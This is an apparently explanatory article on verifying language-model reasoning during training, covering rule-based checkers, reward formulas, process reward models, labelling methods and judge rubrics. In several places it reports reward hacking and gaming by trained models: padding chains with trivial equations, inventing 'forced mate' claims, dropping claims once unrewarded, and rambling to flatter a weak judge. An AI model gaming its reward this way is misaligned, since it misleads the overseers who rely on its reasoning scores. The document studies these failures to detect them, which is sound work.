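An advantage of one pawn (cp = 100) gives a win rate of about 59%. A win-rate claim is therefore "correct" if it matches a particular engine's evaluation at a particular search depth, converted by a particular formula.

Such estimates fluctuate slightly, so numerical claims get some tolerance. Let d be the gap between the model's number and the engine's. The score r is 1 if d is at most δ, 0 if d is more than Δ, and in between

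r = 1 − (d − δ) / (Δ − δ)

For win rates, δ is 0.1 and Δ is 10 percentage points. If the model outputs 87% and the engine gives 84%, then d = 3 and r = 1 − 2.9/9.9, or about 0.71.

The other claims have their own rules. A claim about the size of an advantage scores zero if it names the wrong side as ahead. To get credit for a capture, the model must name the right piece and square. A missing claim scores zero, so the model can't protect its score by leaving out hard claims. One rule checks only internal consistency. The model's final move must be the candidate to which it gave the highest win rate, so a trace can pass this rule even if every win rate is wrong.

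All these choices are debatable, but anyone can see them. A chess coach who thinks ten points is too strict can change one constant and rerun the checker on old traces to see which verdicts change.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

The total reward has three parts:

R = R_form + R_acc + λ × R_reason

R_form rewards the required output format, R_acc rewards the final answer, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts (1 in the chess runs). In the chess experiments, R_acc comes from a small neural network trained to predict the chance of winning after a given move, not from a hand-written rule. The reward as a whole therefore has a learned component, although that network doesn't take the reasoning as input.

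The reasoning reward, R_reason, is a weighted average of the claim scores, Σ w_k × r_k, where the weights add up to 1. If a trace makes four claims that score 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, and the weights are equal, the reasoning reward is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

Kim and colleagues also tried weights that adapt to what the model still gets wrong. For each type of claim, the training program keeps a running average μ of recent scores and updates it after every batch:

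new μ = (1 − α) × old μ + α × batch average

Headroom, the remaining room for improvement, is 1 − μ. Each weight is proportional to e^(headroom / T), and a lower temperature T concentrates the weight on the weakest claims. With T = 0.5, the example works out as follows.

| Claim | Score | Running average | Headroom | e^(headroom / 0.5) | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
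| Capture | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Continuation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.440 | 0 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.295 | 0.147 |

The reward drops from 0.625 to about 0.41 because the model failed the claim that now counts most. (A floor keeps any weight from falling too low. It was 0.05 in the chess runs and would change nothing here.)

The scheme is useful because some claims are much easier to learn than others. In the chess run, the model learned to recognise checks within about 50 training steps. The weight of that claim fell from one seventh to its minimum, while the weight of the continuation claim rose to 0.24. Adaptive weights gave a modest gain over fixed weights when the model started from 10,000 example traces, and cut the average win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points when it started from a million.

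Adaptive weights make the reward harder to audit. The same trace can receive 0.625 early in training and 0.41 later, so nobody can reproduce a logged reward without the weights from that training step. The reward may also fall only because the weights have shifted to harder claims. Developers who use this scheme should log the verdict on every claim and the current weights alongside the total reward.

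### Results in chess and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model. All three were fine-tuned on example traces. Two then went through reinforcement learning, one on answers alone and the other with VPS. Both used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

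| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Then answers only | Then VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Win-rate error (lower is better) | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Captures described correctly | 0.399 | 0.215 | 0.615 |
| Different moves analysed per position | 2.19 | 1.65 | 3.10 |
| Chosen move has the highest claimed win rate | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning improved the model's choice of moves by the same amount. Training on answers alone made most aspects of its reasoning worse, while VPS improved them. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern more strongly. After training on answers alone, its choice of move matched its own win rates in only 31% of positions, compared with 98.5% after VPS.

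The win-rate error needs careful reading because it counts a missing claim as an error of 100 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B ended its answer-only training with an error of 1.0 and a consistency of zero, which are the scores for text that states no win rates. Its move accuracy was 0.546, as good as with VPS. Some of the measured decline in reasoning therefore comes from models that stopped stating win rates once they were no longer rewarded for it. This makes the reasoning harder to check, but a missing claim can't mislead a reader the way a false one can.

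The comparison also favors VPS because the tests measure what its reward trained it to do. Two other tests are more independent of that reward. In the first, Kim and colleagues changed the order of the win rates in a finished analysis and then let the model answer. The VPS model changed its move in 94% of positions and the answer-only model in 42%, so the VPS model relied much more on what it had written. In the second, three language models rated the reasoning of the VPS model and of a model trained on answers alone without any schema. The two models had nearly equal move accuracy, but VPS averaged 3.42 out of 5 and the other model 2.58. One person also rated 50 traces, and these ratings agreed fairly well with one of the three judges (correlations of 0.69 to 0.89).

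Kim and colleagues trained another version with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of the reasoning. This version wrote rambling, self-questioning analyses, which GPT-4o rated 2.25 on average, compared with 3.42 for VPS. They suspect that the judge mistook this style for careful thought. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. The difference in training time is more likely to last. The language-model judge added about 25%, whereas VPS added about 3% because Stockfish had analysed all the positions beforehand.

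Even with good supervision, a general language model could not learn to evaluate positions like an engine. After VPS, its win-rate claims were still off by 22 points on average, more than twice the error at which a claim gets no credit.

Kim and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using two rules. One recomputes each equation, and the other checks that the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning.

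| Training | Correct answers | Correct equations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Then answers only | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Then VPS | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Each rule mostly improved what it checked. With the arithmetic rule alone, 91% of equations were correct, but the answer matched the reasoning no more often than after fine-tuning. Neither rule takes the question into account. In the flawed pens solution, "12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 10 = 160", one of the two equations is correct and the answer matches the last line. If the two rules were weighted equally, the solution would earn 0.75 for its reasoning and full marks for its answer.

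### Other sources of ground truth

Stockfish is an unusually convenient reference because it can evaluate any position and plays far better than the models it checks. For most tasks, someone has to write the rules, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes this as too slow to scale. But some fields already have written procedures, solvers or formal languages that can reduce how much has to be written from scratch.

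Medical reviewers follow such a procedure when they rate how far a clinical trial's design may have biased its results. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, turned it into a judge for a model that reads trial reports. To assess randomisation, the model answers up to four questions by choosing from fixed labels, and a decision tree gives the rating:

- If the report doesn't describe the randomisation, the risk is moderate.
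- If the method was not random, the risk is high.
- If people could predict the sequence, the risk is moderate.
- If the groups probably differed at the outset, the risk is high.
- Otherwise the risk is low.

The reward includes marks at each step for asking the right question and choosing the right label, and one for the final rating. Pronesti and colleagues call this a "verifiable process reward model", although its verdicts come from code rather than a trained scorer. On their main test set, Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.5% accuracy when trained on final ratings alone and 87.9% with the step rewards added. On reviews from outside the training collection, the gain was smaller, from 56.8% to 60.7%. With the step rewards alone, accuracy was only 40.2%.

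Two runs used language models instead of rules to judge the steps and kept the reward for the final rating. They reached 78.2% and 76.8%. Pronesti and colleagues describe this as an improvement on training with final ratings alone, but they report 81.5% for that method, so the language-model judges seem to have made performance worse.

The main weakness of the study is its answer key. The published reviews contained the final ratings but not the answers to the individual questions, so Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, generated those answers from a prompt that gave the correct rating and asked for a justification. Two master's students checked 20 of its traces and found 96.7% of the labels correct. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a trace with four labels has about a one in eight chance of containing a wrong one. The code compares labels consistently, but it will penalise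 a correct answer wherever Llama made a mistake. People have to audit the key against the trial reports, and 20 traces is a small sample for more than 3,000 training examples.

Pronesti and colleagues also prove that their reward favours correct reasoning on average. Let p be the share of a model's traces that are correct, μ_c and μ_i the average rewards of correct and incorrect traces, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, GRPO gives a correct trace an average advantage of

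(1 − p) × (μ_c − μ_i) / σ

This is positive whenever μ_c is greater than μ_i, which the proof assumes. A developer still needs to find out whether the rules do score correct reasoning higher. The same guarantee would hold for a language-model judge that met this condition. The result also concerns only averages, so training can still reinforce a particular bad trace that scores well.

A rule-based judge can check steps in formal logic without an answer key. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose a problem states "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and asks whether C follows. A model first derives B from "if A then B" and "A". To check this step, Z3 takes the two premises and adds "not B". The three can't all be true, so the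 step is valid. The model then derives C from "B" and "if A then B". This time Z3 finds that both premises could be true and C false, so the step is invalid. An outcome check would have accepted the solution, because C does follow from the problem, though only through "if B then C", which the step didn't use.

Most reasoning isn't written in formal logic, so Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label 40,000 steps in formal problems, then trained two language models on the labels to judge steps. They tested the judges on mathematics in ordinary language, measuring the probability that a judge scored a random correct step above a random incorrect one. This rose from 67% to 77% for the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 86% for the one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Although the labels come from a rule-based judge, the trained judges are process reward models, and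 nobody can verify their verdicts on new steps by rerunning Z3.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the proof checker Lean part of the reward. The model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. It argues separately that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle the matter, and it gives a formal proof for each of the first two. Each argument earns its own reward, which affects only the words of that argument, so a bad proof in one doesn't penalise good reasoning in another. Across three small models, the method improved on the strongest alternatives by 1.8% to 6.4% on average. Lean can't check the third argument, which contains no proof, so its reward depends only on whether it fits the right answer and the rest of the response. The proofs in the other two are relevant only if the premises were translated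 accurately into Lean.

Solvers can judge a model's actions while ignoring its reasoning. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on puzzles, giving each move +1 if the solver would have chosen it, 0 if it was legal but not the solver's choice, and −1 if it was illegal. The model solved 81% of Sudokus, compared with 29% when trained on outcomes alone. Because this design doesn't score the text, it avoids the direct pressure on the chain of thought that OpenAI and Google observed, but it also gives no information about whether the reasoning is sound.

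Type signatures, which declare what kind of data each operation takes and returns, are a weaker source of rules but are available for almost any program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives its checks from them, which requires no labels for individual steps. For the pens, such a check could require a whole number, which would reject "169.5 pens" but accept 170.

### DeepSeek-R1 and rules about form

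The rules in *DeepSeek-R1* were much simpler. DeepSeek had already written in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used rules for validation wherever it could, because they were "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The developers required R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside tags but deliberately placed no other constraints on that reasoning, because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

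The resulting chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the developers therefore added a rule that does look at the text:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

The language reward is the share of words in a chain of thought that are in the right language, so a chain of 200 words with 20 in the wrong language scores 0.9. The rule kept the language stable during training. In a test on a smaller model, it barely changed math results and slightly lowered coding results. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the more readable text. The rule checks only language, so a chain full of false statements would still get the full reward if every word were in the right language.

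DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. It did use them for general requests, where it had no reliable rules, and there it ran into reward hacking: the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The developers limited these rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage. They also showed the helpfulness model only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model evaluated the reasoning too, however, so a learned judge did put some pressure on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought.

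Even simple rules about format may be unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, cites evidence that a good prompt and a reward for correct answers can be enough to teach the format. It adds that format rewards may encourage reward hacking.

### How the rules fail, and what the logs show

The table gives five invented log entries for the pens problem. The arithmetic score is the share of equations that are correct, or zero if the parser finds no equations.

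| What the model writes | Equations found | Arithmetic | Answer matches reasoning | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180; losing 20 is normal for a delivery this size; 180 − 20 = 160 | 2 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| A dozen fifteens make 180, and without the 20 broken ones that leaves 160 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 12 × 15 = 180; 180 − 10 = 170 | 2 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| 12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 10 = 160 | 2 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
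| The same, followed by "160 + 0 = 160" eight times | 10 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Some claims have **no ground truth** for a rule to check against. In the first entry, no rule can determine whether losing 20 pens is normal, so the program skips the remark and reports a perfect score. The remark is harmless here, but in a medical or legal argument most of the important claims may be uncheckable. If the score covers only the claims the program could check, a trace with one checkable claim and nine uncheckable ones can get 1.0. The log should therefore show how much of each trace the rules covered. If coverage falls during training while the score rises, the model's mistakes may be shifting to claims that no rule covers.

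**Valid reasoning outside the schema.** The reasoning in the second entry is correct, but it earns zero because it contains no equation. Rules that match final answers have a similar problem with correct answers in an unexpected form. In the mildest case, the reasoning is only worded differently from what the rule expects. In Yuan and colleagues' Sudoku training, a correct digit earned 0 instead of +1 if the solver would have filled in another cell first. Pronesti and colleagues' schema records who in a trial was blinded, meaning kept from knowing which treatment each patient received. Its labels are "participants", "personnel", "both" and "none", so a model has no "unclear" label to use when a trial is described only as "blinded".

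This failure appears in the logs as low reasoning scores on correct answers. It is easiest to spot if the program records "missing" and "false" as different verdicts, even though both earn zero. A general count of format errors is not enough to detect it. After answer-only training, Qwen3-4B no longer made win-rate claims, yet only 0.5% of its outputs counted as format errors.

Forcing a schema on the model did not reduce accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and the smallest chess model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned nothing without one. But people already knew a good schema for these tasks. The model may also come to depend on the format. When the prompt allowed free-form reasoning, move accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points for VPS and 4.1 for answer-only training. The drop was slightly larger for VPS, although Kim and colleagues report that such changes affected it less.

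**Unlisted errors.** The third entry misreads 20 as 10. Its arithmetic is correct and its answer follows from its reasoning, so it gets full marks on both rules. Rule engines that scan records of an agent's actions have the same limit, because they find only the patterns someone has listed. A perfect reasoning score with a wrong answer means that either the rules missed an error or the reference answer is wrong. But if the rules miss an error and the answer happens to be right, nothing in the logs looks unusual. To find those cases, people have to read a sample of traces with perfect scores, which a developer looking for problems would otherwise tend to skip.

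Errors are especially likely to go unnoticed in free text next to a checked label. Pronesti and colleagues' model explains each label in its own words, but no rule scores the explanation. The model can correctly label a trial's method "random" and support the label with a detail that isn't in the report.

**Padding with trivial claims.** The last two entries contain the same flawed solution, but one adds eight trivial equations, which raise its arithmetic score from 0.5 to 0.9. Signs of padding are a growing number of claims per trace and many near-duplicates. Counting each distinct claim once prevents the easiest form of padding, which is repetition. Kim and colleagues do this for repeated chess moves when they evaluate a model.

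Reasoning can also keep the required form but lose its meaning, even without padding. After schema training followed by answer-only training, Kim and colleagues' models often analysed a checking move, announced a "forced mate in 10" that didn't exist, and repeated almost the same text for the next candidate. In a log, such traces have nearly identical values for different moves and wording that hardly varies between positions. VPS penalises false mates and false win rates, so it discourages this particular pattern.

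It is harder to tell whether a correctly completed form influenced the model's decision. A model could choose a move first and then write the highest win rate next to it, which would satisfy the consistency rule. In the test with altered win rates, the VPS model's move usually changed, which shows that the move depends on the win rates but doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

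## Setting up a language model as the judge

A language model can detect mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the misread 20 in the pens problem. To use one as a judge, developers have to decide what it reads, what it returns, and where the standard it applies comes from.

### Three designs

The quickest option is to give a general model written instructions. A program sends it the question, the chain of thought, a rubric and sometimes a reference solution, then extracts the verdict from the reply. This requires no training, and people can change the standard by editing a sentence in the instructions.

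Small changes in the wording of a judge's prompt can have large effects. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted open reasoning models to check mathematical solutions step by step. Changing a few words could move a judge's score on an error-finding test by 3 or 4 points. Many replies also contained no verdict that a program could extract. Some models used the wrong format or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Newer models probably do this less often, but the log should still record missing verdicts separately from negative ones, as with a rule-based judge.

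A process reward model usually returns a number instead of text. It reads the question and the solution up to a given step, and gives that step a score between 0 and 1. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how the Qwen team at Alibaba built one. They took a language model, removed the part that predicts the next word, and replaced it with two small layers that output a single number at the end of each step. Training compares each score r with a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the usual loss, which training tries to make small:

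loss = −Σ [y × ln r + (1 − y) × ln(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The trained model can score every step in one pass over the solution, which takes little compute. But a reviewer who sees 0.4 beside "170 − 10 = 160" learns only that something may be wrong there.

In the third design, the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues' ThinkPRM reads the question and all or part of a solution, checks each step in words, and labels it correct or incorrect. In one of their examples, the solution finds the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a 1 × 1 × 1 cube cut from one corner. ThinkPRM first recomputes the area of the whole block, 2 × (8 + 8 + 4) = 40, as a simple program could. It then checks the next step, which says that the cut removes three small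 faces and exposes three new ones. It reasons about where the cube's faces were and accepts the step. Developers who need a numerical score can use the probability the model assigns to the word "correct", or run the check several times and average the results.

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had another model write checks of solutions that people had labelled, and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. This used about 8,000 step labels, while the model they trained for comparison, which outputs a number for each step, used about 712,000. When they selected checks by the verdict on the final answer alone, they got almost twice as many training examples but a clearly worse judge. Neither method tests the explanations, so a check that reaches the right verdicts for bad reasons can still enter the training data.

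Two weaknesses affect how people should read ThinkPRM's output. Its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so a probability of 0.98 does not mean that 98 out of 100 steps with that score are correct. Once it has marked one step incorrect, it also becomes more likely to mark later steps incorrect.

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that handles one piece of reasoning at a time. The judge reads the question, the earlier reasoning and the new piece, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It doesn't see its earlier verdicts, which should make carry-over from one verdict to the next less likely.

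When a judge evaluates a chain piece by piece, it matters where each piece begins and ends. Developers often split chains at blank lines, which can separate an equation from the sentence that explains it. Xiong and colleagues instead trained their models to mark the boundaries themselves, so that each piece served one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer. For the smaller model, the average number of pieces fell from 9.6 to 6.0 with no loss of accuracy. They also found that splitting at blank lines cuts most open reasoning models' chains into more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each, which are too short to be of much use to a judge.

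Xiong and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label. About 70% of the labels in one set were positive, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 70% of the time. They therefore discarded positive examples until positives and negatives were equally common. When they skipped this step, the judge approved far too often. Removing the written analysis also made the judge worse, especially with the larger of their two models.

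| Judge | Reads | Returns | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Instructions, rubric, question, reasoning, sometimes a reference | Text containing a verdict | The rubric, as the model interprets it |
| Number-per-step model | Question and solution up to the step | A score from 0 to 1 for each step | Labels on steps |
| ThinkPRM | Question and all or part of the solution | A written check and a verdict for each step | Human labels, used to select examples |
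| StepWiser | Question, earlier reasoning and one new piece | A written analysis and one verdict | Success rates of sampled continuations |

### Where the labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected at OpenAI and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024). It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, and OpenAI based its 2023 case for process supervision on it.

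The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct and reasonable in context, with only calculations that a person could easily verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative, including correct ones whose calculations were too hard to check.

Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method. Labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. That is a fairly low threshold, and judges trained on the labels will have learned from some that the researchers would have disagreed with.

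To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current judge, which meant the judge was mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, they estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. It also left the collection with few solutions like the one about the pens, because only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer.

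Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program counts how many of the continuations reach the reference answer. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and two kinds of label:

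soft label = correct continuations / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, otherwise 0

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step 3, but only 2 of 8 after step 4. This suggests that step 4 made success less likely, and a rule that compares the two rates marks it as bad. Math-Shepherd's hard rule doesn't, because two continuations still succeeded. Xiong and colleagues point out that such a rule can't distinguish a step that raises the chance of success from one that lowers it. One of their alternatives divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and marks the step as bad if the ratio is at or below a threshold, such as 0.8.

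| Labelling rule | Calculation for step 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 of 8 succeed, which is more than none | good |
| Soft | 2/8 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, which is below 0.8 | bad |

All three rules measure how useful a step is to the completer, not whether the step is correct. Step 4 might be a valid substitution that leads to an integral the completer usually gets wrong. The success rate would then fall even though the reasoning contained no mistake, and with a stronger completer it might not fall at all. Conversely, the misread 20 in the pens solution gets a good label because it brings the total back to 160.

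Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. A model trained on labels from continuations is closer to a value model, even if its developers call it a process reward model. *SCAN* (2025) also traces much of the noise in these labels to the completer's mistakes.

The hard rule mislabels correct steps more often when the question is harder. If the completer succeeds only one time in ten from a correct step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time (0.9^8), and the rule will mark the step as bad. With sixteen continuations, this still happens 19% of the time. Generating more continuations also takes more compute. Xiong and colleagues used sixteen per piece, and labelling the data for their larger model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs. At sixteen per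 piece, a chain of 150 pieces would need 2,400 continuations.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training judges on human labels, on a language model's verdicts and on continuations. The judge trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, although it had the smallest training set, and the judge trained on continuations was the worst. They then kept only the solutions for which continuations and the language model agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a judge trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on the language model's verdicts for the full set.

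Labels can also come from repeated checks by one model. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check every solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and took the majority verdict on each step. To test the labels, they judged 788 steps themselves without looking at the model's verdicts. The majority verdict matched theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

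Rahman and colleagues also tried giving the model the correct answer. A judge trained on single-check labels made with the answer was better than one trained on single-check labels made without it, but worse than one trained on majority verdicts. The model with the answer tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong, which is the mistake to avoid with the pens solution. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but not those the model makes every time. If all 16 checks misread the question in the same way, they will agree on a wrong label.

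### Combining step scores

Many uses need one score for the whole solution. Suppose a judge gives four steps the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9. The third step is probably wrong, and the three common ways of combining the scores give it very different weight. The second row shows the results when the solution also contains five trivial steps, such as "160 + 0 = 160", which each score 0.99.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean |
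|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| The same with five trivial steps | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The mean is fairly high at first and becomes very high when trivial steps are added, although the suspect step hasn't changed. A policy trained on the mean could learn to pad its reasoning this way. The trivial steps don't change the minimum, and they lower the product slightly.

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which is the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate and the errors independent. The product penalizes long solutions. Thirty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.55, while four steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.66, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps is more doubtful. Using the minimum step score avoids this but makes the result depend on a single score, so one false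 alarm can cause a sound solution to be rejected. The two methods performed similarly in their test, where the judge chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. Selecting by the product gave a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and selecting by the minimum did so for 77.6%.

The choice of how to combine step scores matters more if the judge learned from continuations. Its score after step 4 estimates the chance of success from there, which already takes the first three steps into account. If the score is 0.75 after step 3 and 0.25 after step 4, multiplying them gives 0.19, although the completer succeeds 25% of the time from step 4. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for such judges, while the opposite was true for judges trained on human labels or a language model's verdicts. Wang and colleagues had used the minimum with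 Math-Shepherd.

The drawback of using the last score is that it comes close to an outcome check. The pens solution would score very well. Some judges had drifted toward checking outcomes even when developers used the minimum score. For four published models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Developers can run this test on their own judge without human labels if they log each step's score as well as the total.

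### Writing the rubric

A prompted judge has no step labels to learn from, so its rubric has to state the standard. OpenAI's rule-based rewards from 2024 are still a useful example of how to write one. Mu and colleagues split their policy into short statements because they had observed that language models were more accurate when answering one specific question than when rating a reply against a whole policy. Separate rules then set out which combinations of true and false statements are good. For example, a reply that should refuse a request is ideal if it declines without criticising the user, less good if it declines judgmentally, and unacceptable if it complies.

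The same approach works for reasoning. A short rubric for the pens problem might contain three statements.

| Statement | Verdict on "12 × 15 = 170; 170 − 10 = 160" |
|---|---|
| Every number comes from the question or an earlier step | false, because of the 10 |
| Every calculation is correct | false, because of the 170 |
| The answer follows from the last step | true |

Code can then combine the verdicts, for example by rejecting a solution if any statement about it is judged false. The language model decides only whether each statement is true, and a person who disagrees can dispute one line of the table instead of an overall score. The table also shows that the second statement doesn't need a language model, since a calculator can check it.

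Even short statements can mislead a judge. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind the MathArena evaluation platform graded proofs from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. They rewrote most of the rubrics by hand because the first versions weren't good enough, then used a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Small problems of phrasing were still a major source of disagreement between the jury and human graders. When the three scores were within one point of each other on a seven-point scale, the team used the lowest, because in their experience language-model judges are too generous. They also reviewed every solution by hand.

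Some grading distinctions are hard to put into words. The grading instructions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, allow a proof to skip a step that follows with little work. But they call for a severe penalty if a proof describes a step as trivial when it isn't immediately obvious. Two mathematicians, or two models, could apply this differently to the same proof. Giving the judge a few graded examples near the boundary would probably help more than defining the boundary further.

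Developers can also derive a rubric from a model's past mistakes. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning that had led to wrong answers in programming, mathematics and chemical engineering. One call to a language model shortened each chain to the steps that affected the answer. Another compared the shortened chain with the correct solution, if one existed, and described what had gone wrong. This produced a checklist of about 250 errors for each field. Each entry has a description of fewer than 25 words, a keyword for the kind of problem in which the error can occur, and details that help a judge recognise it.

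The judge uses the checklist in two passes. It first picks the keywords that fit the new chain, then compares the chain only with the errors filed under those keywords. If any error applies, the chain counts as incorrect. The first pass saves money and limits false alarms. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly ticking each entry, it will reject 92% of sound chains when it checks all 250 entries, but only 18% when it checks 20.

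The checklists made the judge better at noticing errors, and people can read and edit them, unlike the parameters of a trained scorer. However, Weir and colleagues extracted errors only from chains with wrong answers, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, as in the pens solution, adds nothing to the list. Shortening the chains also removes anything that didn't affect the answer, which might include a remark about misconduct, so a supervisor looking for misconduct has to read the original chain.

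The prompt also has to specify how the judge should reason. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) tested several formats for marking students' work. All of them put the reasoning before the grade, because a language model produces each word from the words before it, so reasons written after a grade can't affect it. In the loosest format, the model had to reason step by step about each rubric item. In a stricter one, it had to compare the explanation directly with the item, and in the strictest, it had to follow a template and pick out the relevant parts of the student's text.

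*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 comparison, suggests that this kind of structure matters. On two sets of human-graded competition mathematics, letting the judge reason freely made no significant difference to its agreement with those grades and often made its scores less consistent. Deliberately structured reasoning restored the agreement and often improved it. More elaborate procedures, including debates between models, did worse than simpler ones. The most reliable method used a single prompt to have the judge compare the solution with a reference, and it was among the three best for all five models tested.

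How much the reference contains probably matters too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, providing only the correct answer made a single check more useful but biased the verdicts on individual steps. The pens solution ends at the correct answer, 160, so a reference containing only that number would not reveal the error in its first step. A worked solution that includes "12 × 15 = 180" would contradict that step directly.

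A worked solution can also mislead the judge, because a valid proof may take a different route. *RefGrader* (2025) therefore sorts several reference solutions into groups and chooses the group most similar to the proof under review. The judge then looks for errors in the proof and for contradictions with that reference. Letting the judge write its own reference is riskier, because it may make the same mistake as the solution. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mistakes of three automatic judges of reasoning about code, including one that writes its own reference. In 97% of the mistakes traced to that reference, the judge had missed an error.

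### Letting the judge look up evidence

A chain of thought about code may make a plausible but false claim, such as that a library function returns a sorted list, and a judge that relies on memory may share the misconception. In the same analysis, Li, Chen and colleagues found that judges often failed because they hadn't checked a claim against outside evidence. In 85% of those failures, the judge missed an error.

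VERA is a judge that can search the web when it needs to verify a technical claim. It then rates the reasoning from 1 to 10, using written descriptions of the points on the scale. VERA's developers tested it with and without search on four sets of reasoning about programming tasks, measuring how often it scored correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning. On reasoning about bugs in real software projects, it did so 64% of the time with search and 48% without, which is no better than chance (50%). On the other three sets, search added 4 to 8 percentage points.

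The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the bug-fixing set has only 111 examples, 21 of them with correct reasoning. A model with broader knowledge might gain less from searching. But no model's training data can include a private code repository or a library released last week, so some of the benefit should remain even for better models.

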